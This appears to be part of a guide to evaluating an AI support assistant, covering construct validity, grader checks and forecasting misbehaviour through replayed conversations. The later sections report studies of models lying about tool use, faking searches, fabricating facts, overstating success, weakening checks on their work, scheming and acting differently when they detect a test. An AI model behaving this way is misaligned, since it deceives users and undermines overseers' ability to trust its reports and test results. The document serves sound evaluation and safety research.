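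If the assistant always passes a question, the guide also advises running it less often or retiring it, especially when grading is expensive. This makes sense for a suite meant to find faults, but it biases an estimate of the pass rate. If the assistant passes 70 of 100 refund questions and the company retires 20 that it always passes, the score falls to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The retired questions may be the ones customers ask most.

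The company can avoid this by keeping a fixed core of questions for comparing versions and changing the rest as needed. It should hide part of the core from developers, who may otherwise tune the assistant to those questions. The core will still go out of date as company policy changes the expected answers and customers ask about new products. When the company replaces it, it should run the same version of the assistant on both the old and new cores, repeating the runs enough to average out random variation. Any remaining difference in scores comes from the questions, and the company can mark it as a break on its charts. For longer periods, *AI Evals* suggests also tracking product measures such as the number of active users, which don't depend on the test questions.

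## Checking that the suite measures what its name says

Suppose the support company puts its refund questions into a suite called "Helpfulness with refunds", and the assistant scores 90%. Even if the grader is accurate and the questions are as hard as real ones, the score may reflect something narrower than helpfulness, such as knowing the refund deadline. A suite has construct validity if it measures what its name says. Psychologists worked out how to check this in the 1950s, for tests of qualities that can't be observed directly.

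### Where the idea comes from

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the idea after serving on a committee that had to decide what evidence a published test needs. A construct is an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that a psychologist supposes people to have and to show in their answers. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish four types of validation:

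- **Content:** the questions are a systematic sample of the situations that matter.
- **Concurrent:** the scores agree with an independent measure taken at about the same time.
- **Predictive:** the scores agree with something measured later.
- **Construct:** the scores reflect a quality for which no single outcome or list of situations is an adequate definition.

Concurrent and predictive evidence both come from comparing scores with an outside criterion, so psychologists often group them as criterion evidence. Helpfulness needs construct validation because no single criterion defines it. For example, a case may be marked resolved only because the customer gave up.

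To validate a construct, a psychologist works out what else should be true if the test measures it, and then checks. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but claiming that the test measures anxiety requires more evidence, for example that scores also rise with friends' ratings of tenseness but are unrelated to career ambitions. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment.

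Cronbach and Meehl conclude that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The refunds suite could be good evidence that the assistant knows the deadline but poor evidence that it is helpful.

### Evidence for the refunds suite

The company needs to define "helpful" before it can make any predictions. It might call a reply helpful if the customer learns whether she can get her money back and what happens next. Suppose the suite consists of the 100 questions the company generated from complaints about outdated time limits. The grader passes a reply if it applies the 30-day limit correctly and gives the right next step.

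**Content.** To check whether the suite covers what customers need, someone sorts the 100 refund questions that the company drew at random from its traffic:

| What the customer needs to know | Real questions | Suite questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a refund is still possible | 35 | 100 |
| When a refund will arrive | 30 | 0 |
| How to request one | 15 | 0 |
| Why the amount is lower than expected | 12 | 0 |
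| Something else | 8 | 0 |

The suite covers about a third of what customers ask about refunds. It is narrow because the company started from complaints, and most refund complaints were about the time limit. The assistant might also be giving wrong dates for when refunds will arrive, but customers wouldn't notice until the money failed to appear.

If the suite measures helpfulness, its scores should rise with other measures of helpfulness (convergent evidence) and correlate less with measures of other qualities, such as politeness (discriminant evidence). *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) explains that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with a test it should differ from, and recommends measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods.

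Their examples include a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected the classmates' general impression of each child (a halo effect) more than the separate traits.

A language model that grades several qualities could have the same problem. Suppose the grader and the refunds staff each pass or fail the same 100 replies for helpfulness, and then again for politeness:

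| Grader's verdicts on helpfulness compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Staff verdicts on helpfulness | 0.45 |
| Staff verdicts on politeness | 0.40 |
| Grader's verdicts on politeness | 0.70 |
| Number of words in the reply | 0.50 |

Although the 0.45 would look like moderate support for the suite on its own, there is little sign that the grader distinguishes helpfulness from politeness. Its verdicts on helpfulness are closer to its own verdicts on politeness than to the staff's verdicts on helpfulness, and the difference between 0.45 and 0.40 could easily be chance.

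Cronbach and Meehl suggest squaring such correlations to see how much of a score is irrelevant. If helpfulness had nothing to do with length, a correlation of 0.50 would mean that at least 25% of the variation in scores came from something other than helpfulness. The 25% figure overstates the problem here because a reply needs some words to explain the next step. The company can instead compare long and short replies that staff considered equally helpful. If the grader passes the long ones more often, it is rewarding length.

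The scores should also have criterion validity, meaning that they correlate with an outcome, such as whether the customer's case was resolved without a second contact within a week. No customer sent the generated questions, so they have no outcomes. The company has to apply the same grader and rubric to real conversations and compare those scores with the outcomes, which checks the rubric but not the generated questions.

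*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's scores with payments at a Chinese matchmaking service that sells to parents of unmarried adults. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human sales agents on seven qualities, and 25 of those conversations had led to a payment. The overall score had a correlation of 0.27 with payment. The correlation was higher for the scores on finding out what the parents needed (0.37) and knowing when to press on or pause (0.35), but close to zero for the score on remembering earlier details (0.02).

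An average can therefore hide the parts of a rubric that matter. Giving pacing more weight and memory none raised the overall correlation to 0.35, but the researchers chose those weights using the same 60 conversations, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. They also conclude that memory is irrelevant to sales, but a correlation near zero could also mean that the model misjudged memory.

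Their pilot study of 14 conversations had suggested that higher scores went with worse outcomes, but it mixed human agents, who made sales in 60% of their conversations, with an AI agent that made none. The support company could make the same mistake by pooling conversations handled by its staff and its assistant.

Resolved cases are an imperfect criterion too. A customer who correctly learns that she is past the limit may write again to argue, while one who gets a wrong answer may give up. Cronbach and Meehl give a similar example in the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with their sense of touch and later trusted more than touch. When the grader and the outcome disagree, someone should read the conversation before deciding which is wrong. Whether scores predict results after a release needs a separate check.

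### Changing the assistant on purpose

The company can test the suite more directly by changing the assistant in ways that should or shouldn't affect the score. Suppose it makes three modified versions of the assistant that scored 90%:

| Change to the assistant | Expected score if the suite measures helpfulness | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Bring back the 14-day limit | 54% | 75% |
| Add a warm greeting and closing to every reply | 90% | 95% |
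| Let it look up when a refund will arrive | Above 90% | 90% |

With the old limit, the assistant gives wrong answers to the 40 questions about payments made 20 days ago. It had passed 36 of those, so its score should fall by 36 points. The score falls by only 15, which means the grader passed 21 replies with the wrong deadline. The greeting shouldn't change the score, so if the five-point rise persists over repeated runs, the grader is rewarding politeness. Looking up arrival dates would help 30% of refund customers, but the score stays the same because the suite has no questions about arrival dates.

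Microsoft's damaged answers test only the grader, while this procedure also reveals missing questions. It can't show how much each fault matters to customers.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pair of tests on seven language models used as graders. The models judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style or format, and others made small changes that human annotators agreed should alter the verdict. At settings that made the graders comparably stable, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

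As with the true positive and true negative rates, neither figure is enough on its own. The graders were also better at noticing when a claim became broader than when it became more certain, so a refunds grader might miss the difference between "your money should arrive by Friday" and "your money will arrive by Friday". The exact rates may not apply to support replies, but the company can edit its own replies in the same ways.

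A grader could agree with human labels fairly often without judging the quality the labelers had in mind. Chen and colleagues tried simple programs that used only surface features of the text, such as length, on five public sets of labeled pairs. The programs reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels.

Training for the test is another useful change. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Gulliksen's point that a test can still be a valid measure of ability if coaching improves both pupils' scores and their schoolwork, but is a poor measure if only the scores rise. Suppose the company tells its assistant to mention the 30-day limit in every reply and the score rises from 90% to 97%. If the refunds staff see no improvement in real conversations, the suite has mostly measured how well developers prepared for it.

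### What gets lost between a complaint and a score

Some of these problems begin before anyone grades an answer. One complaint might pass through the process like this:

| Stage | Result | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | "Your bot said 20 days was too late. I asked for a person three times and it kept sending me the same page." | |
| Theme | Stated an outdated rule or time limit | She couldn't reach a person |
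| Question | "I paid 20 days ago. Can I get a refund?" | The assistant had already refused her |
| Rubric | Applies the 30-day limit and gives the right next step | Whether she would understand and trust the reply |
| Score | "Helpfulness with refunds: 90%" | Which needs the suite covers |

Each step is reasonable, but the result measures only part of what the customer complained about. The company loses the most information when it assigns her complaint to a single theme, because the question writer never learns that she wanted a person. To prevent this, the company can record every fault in a complaint and link each test question to the complaint behind it. Someone can then read a sample of complaints next to their questions and rubrics and note what is missing.

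Repeating the grading won't show whether the scores measure what they are meant to. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a language model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI. The model rated how much each respondent worried about safety and rights and how much they valued explainability. Five runs gave almost identical scores, with agreement above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the scores correlated at only 0.03 to 0.18 with the same respondents' answers to a survey on those subjects.

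The model may have read the texts correctly. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that the scores reflected how prominently a public document raised a concern, while the survey measure of the same name recorded how strongly respondents said they felt it. Business associations expressed more concern in their public submissions than in the survey.

A vague instruction to the grader can cause a similar mismatch. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers used language models to measure social concepts. In 29, the researchers gave no definition beyond a word or short phrase, such as "offensive". Desai and colleagues warn that this leaves the concept's meaning up to the model. More than three quarters of the tasks had convergent evidence, usually agreement with human labels, but other kinds of evidence were rare and eight tasks had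 no reported validation.

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting language models used as graders, recommends writing down the concept, the criteria that represent it and the limits of those criteria. It also advises against designing an evaluation around what the grader can do. The company might be tempted to grade refund replies on the deadline, because that is easier to grade than whether the customer understood the reply.

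As a quick check, the company can show the questions and rubric to someone on the refunds team, without giving the suite's name, and ask what they test. If the answer is "whether the bot knows the deadline", the company should rename the suite or add questions about customers' other needs.

### How published benchmarks compare

Academic benchmarks often have similar gaps between name and content. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then removed most of the irrelevant ones, leaving 522 for 29 expert reviewers to check by hand.

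One expert answered 21 questions about each of the 445 articles, including how it defined the quality it measured, where its test items came from, how it scored answers and what it concluded. A second reviewer sorted the responses into fixed categories, and the first checked the result. The main counts were:

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
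| Uses at least some items written by a language model | 31.2% |
| Uses random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Elsewhere, Bean and colleagues report that 47.5% of benchmarks included synthetic examples generated to increase their size. They don't explain how this figure relates to the 31.2% in the table.

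The counts are approximate because two experts who reviewed the same 46 articles reached only moderate agreement, with an average kappa of 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, so it can't show how common the same weaknesses are in product tests.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the quality and measure its parts separately.
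2. Control for other skills that affect the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check whether models saw the items in training.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyze the errors.
8. Justify the link between the test and the quality.

The second and seventh would help the refunds suite most. If the grader requires a link in a particular format, the company should test that skill separately so that a formatting error doesn't count as ignorance of refunds. Reading the failures would show how often this happens.

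Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of grade school math problems. They consider it generally valid for that kind of math but want more justification for treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Likewise, for the same set of questions, "Refund deadlines" is an easier name to defend than "Helpfulness with refunds".

### Looking for abilities behind many scores

Ryan Kearns, one of the reviewers' co-authors, tried to put numbers on construct validity in a master's thesis. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the results of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles and detecting sarcasm. If several tasks depend on the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis, a standard method in psychology, uses these patterns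 to estimate a few unseen abilities:

score on a task = sum over abilities of (how much the task depends on the ability × the model's level of that ability) + error.

The error term covers anything specific to one task, such as confusing wording. In human populations this is often enough. But language models also vary greatly in size (number of parameters), and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so factor analysis could produce a factor that reflects size rather than an ability.

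Kearns found signs of this. With five factors, one accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks, and its values rose with model size. Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which includes size as an influence on each ability and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve, since they can't fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. In this model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

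The S-shaped curve seems to have removed the dominant factor, although Kearns credits the size term with showing that the factor was an illusion. In the thesis's own comparison, a version with the curve but no size term produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, but other measures of fit got slightly worse.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task that wasn't used to estimate them. For each task, Kearns fitted the prediction to the lower-scoring 80% of language models and tested it on the rest. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that doesn't separate out task-specific error. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the gain came from one task. The approach is promising, but this is weak evidence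 that it predicts better. It's also little evidence about helpfulness, because all the questions were multiple choice.

A company with one suite and three versions of an assistant can't fit such a model. Kearns describes an earlier factor analysis of 29 language models that scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where 0.90 is the usual minimum. The company can still apply two lessons from the thesis:

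- **A better score may reflect a stronger model overall.** Suppose a larger model raises the refunds score by five points and the scores on billing and account access by the same amount. The suites agree, but this doesn't show that the refunds suite measures anything specific to refunds. A change that should affect only refunds, such as restoring the old limit, is a better test.
- **Conversations can replace systems as the unit of comparison.** Three versions are too few for a useful correlation, but 100 replies from one version are enough for a rough one, as in the comparison with staff verdicts.

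### When a suite only has to catch old faults

A developer could object that all this is unnecessary for a regression test, which checks whether fixed faults have come back. If the assistant once wrongly gave a 14-day refund limit, the test only has to fail when the assistant repeats the mistake. The test doesn't need to represent all refund questions or correlate with customer satisfaction.

This is a good reply, within limits. Cronbach and Meehl note that when a test is a sample of the work itself, the behavior in the test may be "an end in itself". Stating the right deadline is part of the assistant's job, so nobody has to infer a hidden quality from the answer. The company can skip the comparisons with staff ratings and resolved cases, and its questions don't have to match the mix in real traffic.

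The company still has to show that the test catches the fault. The simplest way is to run every question on the old, faulty version of the assistant and on the corrected one. If both versions answer a question correctly, as with those about payments made 10 days ago, the company should keep it only if it serves another purpose. The questions about payments made 40 days ago, for example, are worth keeping because they would catch an assistant that had started promising everyone a refund.

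The fault may return in a form the test doesn't include. An assistant might handle "20 days ago" correctly but fail when a customer writes "I paid on the 3rd". The company therefore needs to test several wordings of each question, and a perfect result is evidence only about the kinds of question it tested.

The excuse also stops applying once someone uses the total score to measure quality, for example by choosing a version because it scored 98% instead of 95%, or by telling the company's managers that the assistant is 98% helpful with refunds. The company then needs the evidence it skipped. Calling the suite "Refund deadline regression test" and reporting which old faults have returned, without a percentage, would make this mistake less likely.

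## Testing the results against behaviour after release

The strictest check on a test suite is to use it to forecast failures in real use. Before releasing a new version of the assistant, the support company records how often it expects each kind of failure, then counts the failures in real conversations after release. If the forecasts are consistently close to the counts, the suite has predictive validity, even if its questions look artificial. Realistic wording and a good grader don't make up for poor forecasts.

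### Writing the forecast down first

Suppose the company uses its suite to forecast the new version's failure rates. After the release, someone who knows the right answers reads 400 conversations drawn at random:

| Theme | Old version's failure rate | Forecast for new version | Found after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Refunds | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Account access | 60% | 45% | 30% |
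| All | 21% | 15.3% | 15.0% |

The overall forecast was almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled out. The forecast for account access was 15 points too high, slightly more than the 14-point margin of error for 40 conversations. The forecast for billing was 2 points too low, which could be chance. A company that checked only the total would trust its account-access questions too much.

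The old version's rates also serve as a forecast that nothing will change. That forecast takes no extra work, and here it was right about billing. The company learns nothing new about failure rates from a suite that can't predict them more accurately than this forecast over several releases.

Before the release, the company should choose the themes, the grader's instructions, the period it will measure and the rival forecast it will compare with its own. Otherwise it can later pick the weeks or the weighting that make its forecast look good.

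### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues made and checked forecasts of this kind for the models behind ChatGPT. Their method, Deployment Simulation, uses no generated questions. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
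4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior, and use the share of replies the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare.

If a customer wrote "Can I get a refund?" and then "It was 20 days ago", the support company would delete the old assistant's answer to the second message and have the new version write one. The old assistant's answer to the first message would stay, so the new version sometimes has to continue from a mistake it might not have made.

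A conversation with five customer messages is five times as likely to supply a message as a conversation with only one. The method therefore forecasts a share of replies, while the company's 21% is a share of conversations. To compare them, the company would have to count the forecast and the outcome in the same unit.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues used only conversations whose users let OpenAI train on their data. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents and anything with an attached file. These exclusions apply to both the forecasts and the outcomes, so good forecasts here are only weak evidence of how well the method would work on the excluded traffic.

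GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing the results of a web search. Using the same grader before and after the release makes the comparison fair, but it hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all invented results both times, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate.

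### Predicting the direction of change

For a release decision, OpenAI first wants to know whether each problem will become more or less common. For nine of the categories it already had a test made of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, which it calls Challenging Prompts. Over three releases, that gives 27 predictions to compare:

| Change in the real rate | Predictions | Right, replay | Right, Challenging Prompts |
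|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Replay did much better than the Challenging Prompts when the real rate changed a lot, which is when a correct prediction matters most. But three of the six misses behind the Challenging Prompts' 54% concern extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay is correct in 9 of 10 and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

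The 92% applies only to rates that changed by at least 1.5 times, and a developer can't know before a release which rates those will be. The developer can see only how large a change the replay predicts, so replay's record on large predicted changes is a better guide to how far to trust it. By the published rates, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12.

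News coverage has made the comparison sound broader than it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* calls the less accurate method "standard tests" and contrasts replay with synthetic questions. That method used the Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that OpenAI selected because they had caused trouble. Williams and colleagues treat them as a strong example of traditional testing because they come from real use. That is reasonable, but the study included no forecasts from synthetic questions, so it is only indirect evidence about them. A synthetic set might do better than a collection of hard cases if its mix of themes is realistic, or it might do worse because its wording is artificial.

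The support company can run the missing comparison itself. Before each of its next few releases, it can record three forecasts: one from its generated questions, weighted by theme, one from replayed conversations, and one that assumes no change. It can then check which comes closest to the model's actual behaviour after release.

### Predicting the rates

It is harder to predict how often something will happen than whether it will become more common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7. The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. An error of 1.0 is a perfect forecast:

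| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error, replay | Error, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
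| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The replay's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools, which became three times as common, almost exactly as predicted. Its least accurate was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

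Over all 20 categories, replay did not beat the forecast of no change. It was closer in 11, but the main test used an average score. For a forecast p and an observed rate r, the score for each category is

−[r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. The score penalizes a forecast for making the observed counts improbable, so large errors on common behaviors cost the most. Replay lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools. Calculator hacking accounts for nearly nine tenths of its total deficit, although replay would still have been very slightly behind without it.

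Williams and colleagues report that replay was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. Some of this difference is expected, because the no-change forecast's error always equals the size of the change, so it does well where little changed.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also not all made before its release. The team filed a first set in March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and filed a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes in the comparison forecasts, and both corrections made replay look worse:

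| Forecasts | Closer than no change | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Second, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The paper acknowledges this and says that the last result shouldn't count as confirmation. On the strictest reading, the only forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either rival, though nine categories are too few to detect a modest advantage. The study is still unusual in publishing its forecasts, its corrections and its largest miss, and a company could do the same even if it never replays a conversation.

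Replay can also find problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that release. But Williams and colleagues worked this out afterwards, and one fairly common behavior shows little about how many new problems such a search would miss.

### Where the errors came from

A replay's results can differ from real use because the replay doesn't reproduce real conditions, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic once that traffic was available. Any gap between the rates in this replay and GPT-5.4's real rates had to come from the replay conditions. The gap between the replay on GPT-5.4's conversations and the one on GPT-5.2's showed the effect of the different conversations.

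The two factors multiply. If the replay conditions halve a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast comes out right by accident.

Most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, arose because the replay did not perfectly reproduce the conditions of real use. If it had, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that produced replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed it. Checking whether the fix works will require data from a later release.

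Changes in traffic still matter. For the typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The change of model mattered more only for the categories with the largest variation. OpenAI may have caused some of the weekly variation, because it changed the models' standing instructions during these periods. The team used a long period of past traffic and now thinks the most recent conversations would have been better.

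For the support company, this means replaying last month's conversations rather than last year's, and reweighting the forecast after the release if some themes have become more or less common.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Replay has another advantage, which is that real conversations don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and say whether each came from real use or from a test. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written before its replies, both for statements that it was in a test of its alignment and for any thoughts about how others might monitor or grade it:

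| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (math competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

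Scheming means secretly working against the developer's aims, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. Across all the conventional tests, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of runs as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

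The first column shows that a model can recognize a test when someone asks it to. It doesn't show that the model noticed while it was answering, or that noticing changed its answer. The model recognized the AIME questions almost every time, but its reasoning about them seldom mentioned oversight. Nearly all of the 26.80% in the second column comes from a single test about sabotaging safety research. None of the conventional tests resembled a set of generated customer questions, so the 99% figure may not apply to the support company's questions. The company can find out by mixing them with real ones and asking the model to tell them apart.

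Studies of whether models behave differently when they recognise a test have reached different results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A wrong description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

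*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), describes a quick experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the prompt, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). Peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison uses only one artificial task. The results may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's, because peralice told the models what the benchmark measures as well as that it exists.

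Researchers can also intervene inside a model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the testers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model was less likely to mention that it was being tested and misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, although suppressing these features may change more than the model's awareness of being tested.

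Recognising a test can therefore make a model look better or worse, or have no effect. The effect may change from one version to the next, so no fixed correction will remove it. It probably matters little when testing whether the support assistant gives the right refund deadline. It could matter when testing whether the assistant claims to have sent a refund when it hasn't, so for that fault the company should compare test results with real or replayed conversations for every new model.

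### Simulated tool responses

Replaying past conversations with an unreleased version is simple when the assistant only writes text. It is harder when the assistant also looks up payments or issues refunds, because the database has changed since the original conversation and the unreleased version could send real money to the wrong customer. Restoring the exact state of every system for every conversation is rarely practical.

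Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.5 played the new agent, and GPT-5.4 invented the responses of the tools it called. To make the responses realistic, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 four aids:

- The original session, so that a repeated request could get the same response
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which harmless commands could run
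- A searchable collection of past tool requests and responses
- Read-only access to network services

Another program built on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulated session can look real and still lead to a bad forecast, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and got rates of misbehavior close to the real ones. They published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but the study doesn't compare them with the model's later behavior. The same model served as both judge and tool simulator, and it may overlook its own habits.

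The support company has an easier task because its assistant uses few tools. If the new version looks up the same payment record as the old one, the simulator can return the stored record. If it looks up something the old version never did, such as when the bank will release the money, the simulator has to generate a made-up answer or read the answer from a copy of the database. The company should mark those conversations and check whether they largely determine the forecast.

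### Public conversations for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To see what an outside group could do, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, which users had with older GPT models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

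This result is better than one might expect from conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) also report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. GPT-5.1's replies still showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the models that originally answered WildChat's users could not have done it.

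Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. To include 95% of the forecasts, the stated range has to extend from about one-eleventh of the real rate to 11 times it. Errors were far larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents and tools, which WildChat's short chats seldom involve. Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for the misconduct categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance, but it became much harder to judge whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

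Sheahan and Carroll also provide a rare comparison with fully synthetic conversations. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and ranked the models by how often GPT-5.4 found a problem. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in generated conversations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models (Kendall's tau of 0.93).

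This suggests that synthetic and real conversations can rank models in much the same way. But newer models do better on both measures, so the agreement may partly reflect release dates. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's totals may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as invented facts, and less on the serious misconduct it was built to find. Neither ranking has been checked against how other companies' models behave in real use.

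For agents, outsiders can use newer collections. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce. Of the sessions from the public SWE-chat collection, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening checks on its work, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. Zhang did not replay any sessions, but sessions like these could be used as starting points for a replay. The difference between the two collections shows that a forecast could depend heavily on whose sessions it starts from.

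Outsiders may also get access by agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week arrangement under which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests on site.

### What replay cannot do

A product without users has no conversations to replay. Before the support assistant's first release, the company could use the opening messages from old chats between customers and staff, though people may write differently to a machine. A general collection like WildChat probably contains too few refund questions to help. For most new products, generated questions and a small survey are the only options.

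Replay also misses rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them. For known risks, researchers can replay more of the conversations where failures are likely, then weight the results to match how common those conversations are in real use. For other risks, somebody has to write the dangerous cases or have a language model generate them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists Deployment Simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

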